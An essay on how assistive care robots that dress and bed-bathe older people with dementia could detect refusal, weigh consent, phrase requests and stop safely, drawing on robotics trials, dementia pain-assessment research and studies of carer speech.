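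Letting the sleeve go slack for a moment might help distinguish between some of the explanations. A snag should stop pulling once the gripper backs off, whereas someone who is refusing will probably keep withdrawing her arm. This test would be easy to build in, but none of the studies described here tried it, and it would not distinguish refusal from pain.

Some designs do not account for refusal. Liu and colleagues describe a wearer's arms as either passively following the garment or actively cooperating with the robot, leaving out resistance. The washing hand that Lakshmipathy and colleagues built moves towards the body until the pressure matches what a clinician applied at the same point in a recorded wash, and backs away if the pressure is too high. If a person shrank from it, the pressure would drop and the hand would follow her. The hand has only washed a mannequin, so this has not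 happened yet.

### What the trials measured

In 168 trials, the force-modulated policy covered an average of 85% of the arm. It covered 86% when participants improvised their movements, but only 60% when they lowered their arms. Participants generally agreed that the force was appropriate and the process comfortable. The robot ended a trial if the force exceeded 18 newtons, slightly less than the weight of a two-litre bottle of water.

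The researchers wanted the robot to cope with uncooperative movements, such as scratching an itch, and chose large movements to imitate tremors, spasticity and shifts of posture. This is worthwhile, because a robot that stopped at every shake would never get someone with a tremor dressed. But pulling away is also an uncooperative movement, and a robot that has learned to keep dressing someone through such movements may continue when a woman is refusing. The trial would still record a high percentage of her arm covered.

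*Dressing in Motion* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that follows a moving arm more closely. Its policy learned from 210 demonstrations on people who kept still. While the policy runs, separate software finds the patch of bare arm just ahead of the sleeve, measures how far it has moved since the last plan, and shifts the gripper's path to match. The researchers designed these corrections to run more than 50 times a second. The policy does not take force into account, although the robot has a safety limit of 120 newtons at the gripper, roughly the weight of 12 kilograms. That limit doesn't show what participants felt.

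The researchers tested the new method against others in 252 trials with nine participants. Each participant kept still until the sleeve was on the hand, then waved, used a phone, reached for an object or moved the arm in some other set pattern. With the new method, the sleeve covered 88% of the arm on average. Participants rated the new method best for comfort and freedom of movement.

Freedom of movement measures whether people can move their arms while the robot dresses them. A wearer could rate it highly without being able to get out of the sleeve, so it doesn't measure the freedom to refuse. Another test suggests that getting out might be hard. Sun and colleagues varied the size and speed of arm swings across 150 trials, and the robot began to lose its place only when the swings reached 80 to 100 cm at nearly one a second, which few frail women of 78 could manage.

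The software already calculates how far the arm has moved and in which direction, so a designer could instead use this tracking to make the robot pause when the arm keeps moving back out of the sleeve. Some researchers have begun to build in responses of this kind. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a system that can pause or abort.

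### Comfort in bed bathing

A robot that washes someone in bed may touch her in several places at once, for example by resting its forearm on her stomach while it wipes her arm. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a robot that has touch sensors along its arm and a force limit for each part of the person's body. When the robot cannot keep within every limit, it protects the most important ones first, using a ranking it learns from what the person tells it.

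The starting limits came partly from a survey of 98 adults with an average age of 58, half of whom reported a disability. They looked at a sketch of a soft, human-shaped robot and marked where they would be comfortable with its touch. They chose arms and hands most often and rarely chose the buttocks or genitals. The researchers set the limit for each body part at 70% of the force that causes pain there, multiplied by how often people chose that part relative to the most popular part. A part chosen a tenth as often as the most popular part would therefore have a limit of 7% of the force that causes pain. That limit would still let the robot touch the part very lightly, although many respondents who left a part unmarked presumably meant that the robot should not touch them there at all.

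Eight people without visible mobility limitations then lay in bed while the robot wiped ground coffee off their arms and legs. Seven preferred the new method to a simpler one that reacted only when a limit was broken. Average comfort was 4.82 out of 5 with the new method and 4.65 with the simpler one. The researchers repeatedly reminded participants to keep still during contact, so the trial does not show what the robot would do if someone pushed it away.

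Participants could complain in ordinary words, which the system converted into a body part and one of four requests: much less force, a little less, a little more or much more. After a complaint, the robot moved away, tested new rankings on a simulated copy of the scene for about 50 seconds, then returned to continue. This is a considerate response to "you're pressing too hard" but a poor one to "leave me alone", which none of the four requests can express.

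None of these studies reports that any participant had a cognitive impairment. The survey does not specify its respondents' disabilities, so a few may have had one, but they were judging a drawing. Samples like these are typical of the field. Samuel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 60 publications on robots that help older people with daily living and found that most were pilot studies with participants who had no identified cognitive impairment.

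### Muscles that resist or help by themselves

Dementia makes the force reading harder to interpret because many people with dementia have paratonia, an involuntary change in muscle tone when someone else moves their limbs. The muscles may resist the movement or actively assist it. *Passive movement therapy in patients with moderate to severe paratonia* (Hobbelen, Verhey and colleagues, 2007) reports that assistance is more common early in the illness and resistance later. Estimates of its prevalence range from 5% in the early stages of dementia to 100% in the advanced stages. The same researchers had earlier found it in about 80% of a group of Dutch nursing-home patients with dementia.

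Resistance from paratonia can look like a refusal. When a robot lifts a man's forearm to put on his shirt, his muscles can tighten involuntarily and increase the force at the gripper, even though he doesn't object to being dressed. If the robot stopped every time this happened, it might never dress him.

The assisting form seems more dangerous, because it can look like assent. When a woman's hand slides into a sleeve as the robot guides it, a carer, or a sensible robot, would normally take this as a sign that she is willing. With paratonia, her arm may be following the movement without her meaning anything by it. Even healthy people do this slightly. *EMG-assessed paratonia* recorded electrical activity in the arm muscles of healthy subjects and found the same pattern as in patients with dementia, though usually too faint for an examiner to feel. The activity was stronger in the muscles that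 help a movement than in those that oppose it.

Movement speed can help distinguish paratonia from refusal. Paratonic resistance is low when someone moves the limb slowly and high when they move it fast. *Neurophysiological correlates of passive movements are speed- and type-dependent* also reports that people with paratonia show more muscle activity during continuous movement than during movement with breaks. A robot could therefore slow down, which it should do anyway, and pause between movements to see whether the resistance fades. But a frightened person may also relax when the robot slows down, so a drop in resistance would not prove willingness.

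Fear and muscle tone also affect each other. The severity of paratonia can vary with how relaxed the person is, according to *A Randomized, Placebo Controlled Pilot Trial of Botulinum Toxin for Paratonic Rigidity*. If the woman stiffens more than usual this morning, the stiffness may be involuntary but still a sign that the robot scares her. Lewy body dementia can also cause Parkinson-like stiffness, and Hobbelen and colleagues note that when resistance is very high, an examiner cannot move the limb fast enough to tell paratonia from Parkinsonian rigidity.

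The plan for one trial was that therapists would move patients' stiff limbs three times a week, with a representative's permission, and would exclude any patient who showed disapproval in words or in any other way. Most of the patients were likely to have advanced dementia and be unable to speak, so therapists would have to judge whether resistance in a stiff arm was a sign of disapproval. The plan does not explain how. An experienced therapist may well be able to tell, but nobody has written down how in a form that an engineer could use.

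### Reading pain in dementia

Researchers have studied how to recognise pain much more than how to recognise refusal, and most of the pain research relies on human observation. *Pain Cues in People With Dementia* (Smrke, Milošič and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies, of which 29 used human observation alone and five also used software. Facial expressions were the most common cue, followed by body movements.

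Observers usually fill in a scale, such as the widely used PAINAD. It gives 0 to 2 points each for breathing, sounds of distress, facial expression, body language and how easily the person can be consoled, and a total of 2 suggests pain. Two observers tend to give similar scores, but they can agree and still be wrong. *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia* reviews studies in which coders of facial movements agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.94, but their results correlated at only 0.12 to 0.46 with the measures used to check them.

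The best available check is to ask the person. *Probable Pain on the Pain Assessment in Impaired Cognition (PAIC15) Instrument* compared another observer scale with patients' own reports and found considerable numbers of both false alarms and misses. The scale also matched a measure of general discomfort almost as well as it matched another pain scale, so it may be detecting distress of any kind. According to the same paper, about a quarter to a third of people with moderate to severe dementia cannot report their own pain. Most can, which is a good reason for a robot to ask "Does that hurt?" before it analyses the person's face.

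PainChek, a commercial app, automates part of the observation. It scans the face for three seconds for nine features, such as tightened eyelids, and a person then scores 33 other signs. In *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025) tested the app on 63 patients with dementia, whose average age was 84. They found that two raters' total scores agreed well, and concluded that the app is valid and reliable on hospital wards.

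When patients were resting, the two raters chose the same category of pain 78% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.15, because nearly everyone was rated as having no pain and the raters would often have agreed by chance. A statistic less affected by such lopsided data gave 0.76. PAINAD detected pain in 40% of resting patients, while only 14% of PainChek ratings indicated pain. The two tools agreed better just after patients had moved, which is closer to what happens in dressing. But the researchers did not observe personal care, so the study does not show how the app performs while someone is being undressed.

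PainChek counts "resisting care" as a sign of pain. This is reasonable on a ward, because untreated pain often makes people reject help. But it is a problem for consent, since a woman who refuses the robot only because she dislikes it will get a higher pain score. A carer might then give her a painkiller and start the robot again.

Sedation can make a refusal harder to recognise, because a sedated resident may resist the robot less without being any more willing. *Pain Assessment for Individuals with Advanced Dementia in Care Homes* describes a study in which residents with major behavioural disturbances received more sedatives, while high pain scores did not lead to painkillers. The study had weaknesses, including the pain scale it used, but the risk is serious.

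Detecting pain is useful mainly because it gives the robot a reason to stop. The robot does not have to decide whether a grimace means pain or refusal before it lets go, since either is reason enough. It should not discount a refusal because it has detected pain.

### How sure the robot should be

No reading is certain, so a designer has to decide how confident the robot must be before it continues. Let p be the probability that the woman is willing, B the benefit of continuing rather than stopping if she is, and H the harm of touching her if she is not. B includes sparing her the cold of sitting half dressed.

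If the robot continues, it gains B with probability p and causes H with probability 1 − p. On average, continuing is worthwhile only if:

pB > (1 − p)H

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives pB > H − pH. Adding pH to both sides gives p(B + H) > H, and therefore:

p > H / (B + H)

If the harm equals the benefit, the robot may continue whenever p, the probability that she is willing, exceeds 0.5. If the harm is nine times the benefit, p must exceed 0.9, and if it is 99 times the benefit, p must exceed 0.99. The required confidence depends only on this ratio. Changing a wet pad may be three times as beneficial as putting on a cardigan, but if being touched there against her will is also three times as bad, the robot needs the same confidence for both.

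An invented example shows how hard it is to reach 0.9. Suppose again that the woman is willing on 80 mornings out of 100 and resists on 10 of the other 20. She also pulls away on 8 of the 80 mornings when she is willing, because of a snag or a sore shoulder.

| What she does | Willing mornings | Unwilling mornings | Probability that she is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls away | 8 | 10 | 0.44 |
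| Does nothing | 12 | 8 | 0.60 |
| Moves her hand into the sleeve | 60 | 2 | 0.97 |

The robot should stop when she pulls away. It should also not continue when she does nothing, because 0.60 is far below 0.9. It needs a positive sign to continue, and even that may not be enough if she has paratonia. If her arm slid into the sleeve by reflex on 7 unwilling mornings instead of 2, the probability would drop from 0.97 to just under 0.9, and the robot would need other evidence, such as a spoken answer.

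With this caution, the robot in the example holds back on 38 mornings, including 20 when she would have been happy to continue. The rule also doesn't prevent all unwanted touching. A robot that only just cleared 0.9 every morning would dress her against her will about 36 times a year.

The larger problem is that nobody can yet calculate p for a real person with dementia. Software learns what a refusal looks like from recorded refusals, and trials with willing volunteers contain almost none. A robot trained on data from such trials could report that a woman is 95% likely to be willing when the true figure is 60%. Researchers cannot ethically provoke people with dementia into refusing care, but with suitable permission they could record refusals that happen during ordinary care and have people who know each resident label them. Until someone does this, a designer should treat any such percentage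 as a guess and set the robot to stop early.

### Who sets the harm

Engineers already assign numbers to harm, usually without presenting them as ethical choices. In the force-modulated system, the penalty rises with force up to 8 newtons and then stays flat, so a pull of 17 newtons was penalised no more in training than one of 8. The maximum penalty took 0.1 off a score that ran from −1 to 1. The 18-newton limit came from an earlier study. These settings are reasonable for healthy volunteers who can ask to stop, but nobody chose them to reflect how bad it is to undress someone who objects.

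Force is also the wrong measure of that harm, H. A robot could stay within every comfort limit while washing a woman between the legs with less than a newton of force, but if she were begging it not to, H would be enormous.

Manufacturers and care homes should not be the only ones to set H, because they have an interest in completed dressings, which a low H or an exaggerated B would serve. If a designer valued a completed dressing at three times the harm of an unwanted one, the formula would let the robot continue at any probability above 0.25, even when she was probably refusing. A regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum p for each kind of task, whatever B and H a company claims.

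The woman herself, in a lucid period, is the best person to set H above that minimum. Someone could ask her how many mornings she would put up with the robot stopping for no reason to avoid being dressed once against her will. If she answers nine, then H is nine times B and the threshold is 0.9. She might say three for a cardigan but "as many as it takes" for her underwear, in which case no threshold is high enough and a person should help her with it.

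## How the way a robot asks changes the answer

When a robot cannot tell from the 78-year-old woman's arm whether she is willing to be dressed, it can ask her. Her answer would usually be better evidence than a sleeve that slides on easily, but what she says depends partly on how, when and how often the robot asks. A change of wording could make her say yes more often without making her any more willing.

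### What a yes to a cardigan can mean

Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, used the common law on deliberate wrongs, such as battery, to distinguish the kinds of consent a robot might rely on. Actual consent is a person's willingness, which is a state of mind. A user may express it by saying "You can put my cardigan on", or the robot may infer it when she holds out her hand to the empty sleeve. Spoken consent can also be indirect. "It's chilly in here" might be a request for the cardigan or a remark about the window.

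The robot's question can be indirect too. In one of the paper's examples, a head waiter says "May I?", a customer holds out his arms, and the waiter takes off his coat. Neither mentions the coat, but both know that waiters take customers' coats. A woman who does not recognise the robot beside her bed has no similar knowledge of what it does, so the robot should mention the cardigan when it asks.

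Apparent consent occurs when a resident is not willing but someone reasonably believes that she is. For example, she might raise her arm to point at a bird, and a robot helping her dress might treat this as agreement and slide her sleeve on. Sarathy and colleagues think that apparent consent can excuse the touch but that the touch is still wrong. The excuse fails if the person relying on it knows that she dislikes such touch, so a care home could not use it after recording that she hates having her arms handled.

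Presumed consent applies when someone knows that another person has not agreed but reasonably believes that they would if asked. Putting the cardigan round the user's shoulders during a fire evacuation might qualify. The law mostly limits presumed consent to emergencies and to minor, customary contact, such as tapping a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions. Ordinary dressing does not qualify, because the robot has time to ask.

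Constructive consent goes further and lets someone act despite an explicit objection, if a reasonable person would have agreed. The paper's example is a police officer who makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident. This seems unlikely to justify putting a cardigan on the woman when she objects. If she lacks capacity and is dangerously cold, best-interests law allows others to keep her warm without pretending she agreed.

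A user may consent reluctantly, as when she says "Oh, go on, then" and turns her face to the wall. That may satisfy the law, but Sarathy and colleagues think others should still respond to her reluctance. The robot could offer her a blanket instead.

The paper also sorts the cues people give. "Yes, the blue one" grants consent, and "no" denies it. "Not yet" withholds it for now. "Take it off", said when the sleeve has reached her elbow, revokes it, and "only if you leave it undone" attaches a condition. A robot that recognises only yes and no will mishandle some of these. If it treats "not yet" as a refusal, she may go without a cardigan she wanted ten minutes later. If it treats "only if you leave it undone" as a yes, it will button the cardigan against her wishes.

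The scheme is useful for designers, but the paper does not test any robots, and its treatment of capacity is crude. It includes "the mentally disordered" among those who cannot consent, as though a diagnosis alone were enough to show that someone can't. Even on a morning when the woman is confused, the robot needs to distinguish her "not yet" from her "no".

### Requests on hospital wards

The closest study of how people with dementia respond to requests for care comes from VOICE, a British project that developed communication training for hospital staff. *When people living with dementia say 'no'* (O'Brien, Beeke and colleagues, 2020) analysed 41 videos of 26 staff working with 26 patients on wards for older people. All the patients had dementia and lacked the capacity to consent to the study, so a relative or other unpaid carer advised on whether they should take part. The staff made more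 than 600 requests, and patients refused something in 28 of the videos.

The researchers looked at two features of each request. Entitlement is how much the speaker acts as though they have the right to ask, and contingency is how much they allow for things that might get in the way. A nurse who says "I was just wondering if I could help you" shows little entitlement and allows for many possible obstacles. One nurse used this opening when she wanted to relieve the pressure on a patient's bottom. After a second's silence, the patient said no. "Is it okay if I…?" and "Do you mind if I…?" also came before flat refusals.

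Patients accepted requests that staff phrased more confidently. When staff announced what they were about to do and then added "is that okay?", patients in these recordings assented every time. One man had already refused a shave that morning. A different nurse walked him down the ward, told him that they were just going to use the bathroom, have a quick shave and get him ready for the day, and asked if that was all right. He said "yeah". Staff also used "let's" and "I need to", and made tasks sound smaller with words such as "just" and "little".

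O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a patient who is unsure why she is in hospital, or unsure who is speaking to her, may take a tentative request as a sign that the task does not matter. This is plausible, and it means that a very polite question can also mislead.

The study cannot show how much the wording matters. The researchers did not assign the phrases at random, and the paper does not report how often each kind of request failed. Staff may have asked more tentatively when they already expected a refusal, and the man may simply have changed his mind about the shave. The researchers also did not film intimate care, and they excluded patients who also had Parkinson's disease. A robot might also have more or less authority than a nurse.

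A robot that copies the successful phrases may get cooperation rather than consent. The staff wanted patients to cooperate with care that others had generally judged to be in their best interests. A confident request that spares a patient a struggle benefits her, but her "yeah" does not authorise the care, which has to rest on that earlier judgement. MDU Journal, which is written for doctors, explains that people normally play down their authority when they ask for something, partly to give others a chance to say no. A robot asking for consent has to keep that chance open. NIHR, the British research funder, notes in its summary of the study that no form of request overrides a patient's right to refuse.

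### Baby talk

Carers often speak to older people in a style that sounds like baby talk, which researchers call elderspeak. *The two faces of elderspeak* (2026) gives the example of a carer who says, "we're going to put our sweater on now, aren't we?" A language model trained on carers' actual speech could easily reproduce this style.

For *Rejection of Care in Hospitalized Persons Living With Dementia*, Shaw, Ward and colleagues (2021) observed 88 care encounters between 16 patients with dementia and 53 nursing staff at a hospital in the American Midwest. They recorded what the staff said and used a standard scale to note when patients resisted. Elderspeak took up 28.7% of the time staff spent talking to patients, and patients resisted in 48.9% of the encounters. Only three encounters contained no elderspeak, too few to show how patients respond without it, so the useful comparison is between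 encounters with more elderspeak and those with less.

According to *Attention to Elderspeak* (2026), a review for nurses, observational studies have found that elderspeak can double the odds of resistance. If a resident would otherwise resist one wash in four, the odds are 1 to 3. Doubling them gives 2 to 3, or two washes in five. Some of that difference may arise because carers start using elderspeak when someone is already upset.

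The phrases linked to resistance in these studies resemble phrases that came before acceptance in the ward recordings. *Do Older Adults Appraise Elderspeak Communication as Patronizing or Respectful* (Shaw, Ward and Weimar, 2023) describes a coding scheme that counts the collective "we", minimising words, instructions and tag questions as elderspeak. The nurse's successful request for a shave had a "we", a "just" and a short question at the end.

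Both findings could be right, since O'Brien and colleagues focused on the patient's reply to each request, while a resistance scale covers what happens during the care. A woman might say "yeah" to putting on a cardigan, then resist the second sleeve. The tone of voice may also do more harm than the words. *Understanding Elderspeak* (Shaw, Gordon and Williams, 2020) reviewed 83 articles and found that studies disagreed about whether elderspeak helps people understand, partly because they defined the term differently.

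The safest choice for a robot is probably to keep the short sentences and drop the rest. It can use an ordinary adult voice, call her by the name she prefers, and say "your cardigan" rather than "our cardigan". None of these studies tested a robot's speech, so this advice is only a precaution.

### What to say before touching someone

The purpose a robot gives for its touch can change how people feel about being touched. Chen, King and colleagues (2013), in *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context*, had a robot called Cody wipe the forearms of 56 students as they lay on a hospital bed. Cody made the same movements each time, but it told half the students that it was cleaning their arm and gave the others words of comfort, such as "Everything will be all right". In the comfort group, 10 of the 28 students agreed that they would have preferred the robot not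 to touch them, compared with one of the 28 in the cleaning group.

*Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver* (Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo, 2022) found a similar preference among 163 people who watched videos of a robot with a patient. Viewers who saw the robot touch the patient rated the touch 7.3 out of 9 for appropriateness when the robot was taking his temperature, and 4.5 when it was patting his arm to comfort him. A dressing robot should therefore give the practical reason for each touch, and probably should not pat people to calm them.

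Chen and colleagues also expected people to like a warning. Half the students heard the robot speak before it touched them, and half afterwards. Those who were warned reported more arousal and less positive feeling, and were more inclined to wish the robot had not touched them. Only the difference in arousal was still significant after the researchers corrected for the number of measures.

These results do not justify having robots touch people without warning. In the comfort group, the "warning" did not mention touch. The students had not known that the robot would touch them, and three of those who heard it speak first said its voice had startled them. One described the voice as "thundering". Fifteen students, 11 of whom had received no warning, said they would have liked one. Measurements of sweat on the skin suggest that the robot's first action raised arousal by about the same amount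 whether it spoke or reached out. The arm took seven seconds to arrive, which may have been enough warning for someone who could see it coming.

A person with a jumper over her head cannot see a touch coming, so the robot should tell her first. This warning should not be the first sound it makes that morning. The robot could greet her quietly, wait for her to look round, and name the touch just before it happens. A long explanation is risky even for healthy people. Chen and colleagues excluded six students from their analysis for misunderstanding what the robot was trying to do.

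Another approach is to let the person begin the contact. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance*, Leven, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) had a robot walk beside 24 healthy people aged 68 to 88, none of them cognitively impaired. In one condition, the robot offered its arm, said "Please put your arm on mine", and waited until the person did. Before each stop, it said it was about to halt and asked the person to let go. Participants rated this condition 8.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.6 for walking without contact, 8.5 for holding the robot's wrist and 7.4 for linking arms. One measure of skin response suggested slightly more stress when people rested an arm on the robot's or linked arms with it than when there was no contact.

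The experiment compared ways of touching, not ways of asking, so it does not show that the invitation made people more comfortable. The idea still suits dressing. A robot could hold the sleeve open and wait for the woman to put her hand in, and if she did not, the robot would do nothing more. This would not work for washing her back or changing a pad, because the robot has to touch her first.

Staff who use social robots already have to judge whether people with dementia are willing. Ware, Rigaud and colleagues (2025), in *Development of an ethical framework for the use of social robots*, interviewed 20 professionals in and around Paris, but no older adults. They treated consent as something staff obtain once and assent as something staff must keep checking. The professionals differed on what counted as refusal. A geriatrician counted even slight disagreement, while an activity leader thought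 there might be something to build on if the person did not scream, cry or try to leave.

One psychologist sometimes placed a robot seal on a seated patient's lap and watched her reaction, without asking for explicit consent. That seems reasonable because she can push the seal off. A dressing robot tested this way would touch her before anyone knew whether she consented.

### Answers that tell the robot nothing

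People may say yes because the question steers them towards it, the speaker seems to be in charge, or agreeing is easier. *Words and Language Matter* (2026), an article on how health workers speak to older people, warns that tag questions create an illusion of choice without inviting an answer. "We'll pop your cardigan on, shall we?" is an example. People may also go along with something they don't want. Eleven of the 56 students in Chen and colleagues' study would have preferred the robot not to touch their arm, yet all 56 let it do so a second time. They were healthy adults who had every reason to think they could refuse.

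Suppose again that the woman is willing to wear her cardigan on 80 mornings out of 100. The robot asks, "Would you like your cardigan on, or shall I leave it?" She accepts on 64 of the 80 willing mornings and on 2 of the 20 unwilling ones. When she accepts, the chance that she is willing is 64 out of 66, or 97%.

The makers then change the wording to "I'm just going to put your cardigan on, all right?", and she says yes every morning, up from 66% of mornings. But the chance that she is willing when she says yes is now only 80%, the same as the robot could have assumed without asking. That is below the 90% it needs if an unwanted dressing is nine times as bad as a wanted one is good. The robot now dresses her against her will on 20 mornings out of 100, instead of 2.

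When the robot asks the open question, she turns down the cardigan on 16 mornings when she would have been happy to wear it. Some of those refusals may happen because a tentative request makes the task sound unimportant, a problem O'Brien and colleagues describe. To avoid this, the robot should make the task sound important by giving her the reason, while still letting her say no: "Your nightdress is wet. Shall I help you change it, or shall I wait?" It should not say "I need to", because it has no needs, and it should not call a fifteen-minute dressing quick.

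A robot that helps a woman dress can check whether her yes reflects what she wants by asking "Shall I start?" on some mornings and "Shall I wait?" on others. If she says yes to both about equally often, she is probably being polite, and the robot needs some other sign, such as her putting her hand into the sleeve. The robot can check her choices in a similar way by changing the order of the options. If she always picks whichever cardigan it mentions last, her answer reflects her memory rather than her taste.

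### One question, seven or 21

Asking more often to guard against yes-saying causes other problems. Someone who has to approve every movement may become tired or cross. A person who has forgotten the last question may wonder why a machine keeps asking about her clothes, and one who remembers it may think her first answer was wrong. In one of the ward recordings, a therapist who wanted to wipe a patient's mouth got no reply to "is that okay?" and asked again before the patient said "yeah". The patient may have agreed, or may just have wanted the therapist to stop asking.

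There is little direct evidence on repeated questions. Another NIHR summary, of research into dementia care in hospitals, reports that staff often met difficult behaviour with repeated instructions and raised voices, and that resistance was usually a reaction to how staff delivered care. That research concerned instructions rather than questions, and the raised voices may have mattered more than the repetition. Other researchers offer sensible opinions rather than results. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues advise designers to use short prompts and clear confirmation phrases and to limit unnecessary prompts, and Sarathy and colleagues think having to approve every motor movement would be a burden.

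The time and the risk of error add up quickly. Suppose the woman changes into seven garments, each involving three parts of her body. Each question and answer takes 20 seconds, and the robot has an independent 2% chance of mishearing each answer.

| When the robot asks | Questions | Time spent asking | Chance of mishearing at least one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per session | 1 | 20 seconds | 2% |
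| Before each garment | 7 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 13% |
| Before each body area | 21 | 7 minutes | 35% |

Practice on the wards gives some support to asking once per session. Once a patient had agreed to an activity, staff generally gave instructions for the later steps without asking about each one. A physiotherapist whose patient had agreed to walk told her to keep hold of her frame, turn round and lower herself slowly into the chair. The patient let out long "ah" sounds as she turned and said "oh god" once she was down. She may have been in pain or just finding it hard work, but nobody asked. A single agreement works less well for dressing, because the woman being dressed may not have pictured the robot removing her underwear when she agreed to get dressed, and she may have lost capacity by the time it did so.

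Asking before each garment fits the French professionals' practice better. One psychologist explained that residents or relatives give general consent to a home's activities on admission, and that staff then look for assent to each activity. But permission matters more for some garments than for others. Sarathy and colleagues describe two people sharing a library table, where one can move her books freely until they cross an imaginary line down the middle, at which point she needs the other's permission. For most people, taking off a nightdress crosses a similar line, while putting a cardigan on over a blouse does not.

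The case for asking by body area is that people feel very differently about being touched on different parts. Chen and colleagues cite observations of older hospice patients, who were comfortable with a nurse's touch on the arm or shoulder when it was part of a task, but uncomfortable with touches on the face or leg. The bed-bathing survey by Madan and colleagues also found large differences between body parts. These findings suggest that a user who agrees to help with her sleeve may still object to being touched on the chest, but not that she wants separate questions about her elbow and her shoulder.

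No study cited here compared the three schedules, with or without a robot. A reasonably designed robot would ask before it starts, before it uncovers her, and before it touches any private part of her body, unless she has just agreed to that touch. In between, it could name the next step, hold out the sleeve and wait for her. If she goes several minutes without speaking or moving to help, it should ask again, even if nothing else has changed.

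## Stopping, trying again or going ahead after a refusal

When the 78-year-old woman refuses to be dressed, a robot can stop, try again later or go ahead. Stopping is usually right, but if the robot lets go and moves away when a sleeve is only up to her elbow, it may leave her cold, with one arm stuck. Trying again can help if the first attempt hurt her, though it can also wear her down. The law sometimes lets a human carer go ahead, but it is much less clear that a robot ever should.

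### A robot that pauses, slows and gives up

Rafiq and colleagues built a dressing robot that responds in stages when something goes wrong. It pulls a jacket sleeve up the user's left arm, then holds the jacket open so that she can put her right arm in herself. To choose the robot's force thresholds, the pulls at which it slows, pauses or stops, the researchers measured the force an occupational therapist used to pull a sleeve onto seven healthy volunteers, who held their arms in stiff postures common after a stroke. The therapist did this 28 times in all. The researchers classed forces up to 15 newtons as normal, forces from 15 to 35 newtons as a possible snag, and anything above 35 newtons, about the weight of 3.5 kilograms, as hazardous.

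When the force exceeds 35 newtons, the robot pauses and sends a typed message asking the user whether she can free the cloth or wants to stop dressing. If she offers to help, the arm yields so she can adjust the jacket, and it continues once she confirms the snag is gone. If she can't help, the robot can back off and try a slightly different path. After 40 seconds without success, it opens its gripper and moves away.

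The robot handles pain separately. When a user types that she is in pain, it offers to continue more gently, which means more slowly, or to stop for good. If the robot is already at its lowest speed and she asks for a further reduction, it ends the session and tells her that it will call for assistance. She can also type "pause" or "stop the dressing" without giving a reason.

Two healthy people from the research group took part in the trials. The researchers caused the snags deliberately, for example by trapping cloth against the robot's frame.

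| Response tested | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| User frees the cloth | 12 | Cleared 25 of 31 severe snags; the user ended the dressing in the other 6 |
| Robot frees the cloth | 9 | Cleared 20 of 23 severe snags; time ran out on the other 3 |
| User reports pain | 3 | Finished one dressing; ended two with the sleeve at the elbow |
| No safeguards | 3 | Force rose to between 40 and 60 newtons; the user pressed the emergency stop every time |

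When a snag was cleared, it took about seven seconds on average, whoever freed the cloth. The safeguards clearly helped with stuck cloth. But the participants were healthy colleagues who could type a reply and pull a jacket straight, so the trials provide little evidence about frail people who can do neither.

The thresholds would also work badly for a reluctant person. If the woman pulled her arm back with a force of 9 newtons, the system would class that as normal dressing. Even a harder pull might not stop the robot quickly. In one trial log, the force took seven and a half seconds to climb from 15 newtons to 35, and the robot paused only at 35. In another, the robot was clearing a snag by itself, and the force passed 35 newtons four times in 27 seconds before the robot gave up. If the snag had been a woman trying to get her arm out, the robot would have pulled against her four times.

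Slowing down is also a poor response to some kinds of pain. Someone with a sore shoulder may need the robot to lower her arm, and a slower lift would just prolong the pain. The call for assistance is a good idea, but the trials did not test whether anyone would come.

### Where it is safe to stop

Two of the three pain trials ended with a sleeve at the elbow. A healthy volunteer can slip it off, but the 78-year-old woman may be too stiff to reach behind her, and she could fall if she stands up with a jacket trailing from one arm. Even a few seconds with a jumper over her face could be frightening.

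A safe stopping point is a stage of the task at which the robot can withdraw without leaving the person trapped, cold, exposed or off balance. With a cardigan, there is one before the first sleeve reaches her hand, and another between the sleeves if she is wearing something warm underneath. With a jumper, there is no safe stopping point from when it covers her eyes until her face is clear. Changing a pad also involves a long stretch without one, because she is uncovered from when the old pad comes off until a clean one is on or somebody covers her.

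A robot that is pulling on a user's sleeve should stop as soon as she objects, at any point in the task, and only then work out how to withdraw. It can usually let go of the cloth at once. A robot that is rolling or lifting her could drop her by letting go, so it has to lower her gently first.

Getting back to a safe stopping point can mean touching her after she has refused. The problem with sending the robot to the nearest safe point is that, once the sleeve was past about the elbow, the robot would finish putting it on despite her refusal. Suppose her arm is 60 cm long, the sleeve has covered 40 cm, and the robot moves it at 5 cm a second. Finishing would take four seconds and going back would take eight, so the robot would finish.

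A better rule would be for the robot to go back the way it came, but only if she lets it. If she is still pulling, the robot should drop the cloth, move its arm to where she can see it, and call a carer.

Good planning makes these situations rarer. The robot could use clothes that open at the front, uncover one part of her at a time and keep a warm towel within her reach. It could also ask again just before a step that it can't safely stop partway through. For example, it could say, "This goes over your head for a moment. Shall I?" so that she can refuse while refusing is still easy.

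### Trying again with something changed

People with dementia often refuse a wash because of how someone is washing them. In a randomised trial published in 2004, Philip Sloane and colleagues tested two gentler methods in 15 American nursing homes, with 73 residents who had dementia and became agitated when staff bathed them. One was person-centred showering, in which staff adapted the shower to the resident's comfort and preferences. The other was the towel bath, in which the resident stayed in bed under a large, warm, damp towel and staff cleaned her through it with no-rinse soap.

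Aggressive behaviour fell by 53% with the adapted shower and by 60% with the towel bath, compared with 7% among residents who had their usual showers. NICE, which writes guidance for health and social care in England, reports in *Dementia* (2017) that residents who had the adapted shower averaged 0.94 fewer aggressive acts per 15 minutes than those who had usual care (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 1.75 fewer). Those who had the towel bath averaged 1.08 fewer (interval 0.30 to 1.86). Both methods also reduced discomfort, and the towel bath reduced it more.

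Those percentages make the benefit look more certain than it is. Most of the difference was in grabbing and attempted aggression. Hitting, biting and kicking did not fall significantly, and neither did shouting, crying or the share of the time residents were agitated. Each group had only 24 or 25 people. But later research supports the approach, including a 2014 trial with 240 residents that also found less agitation and aggression.

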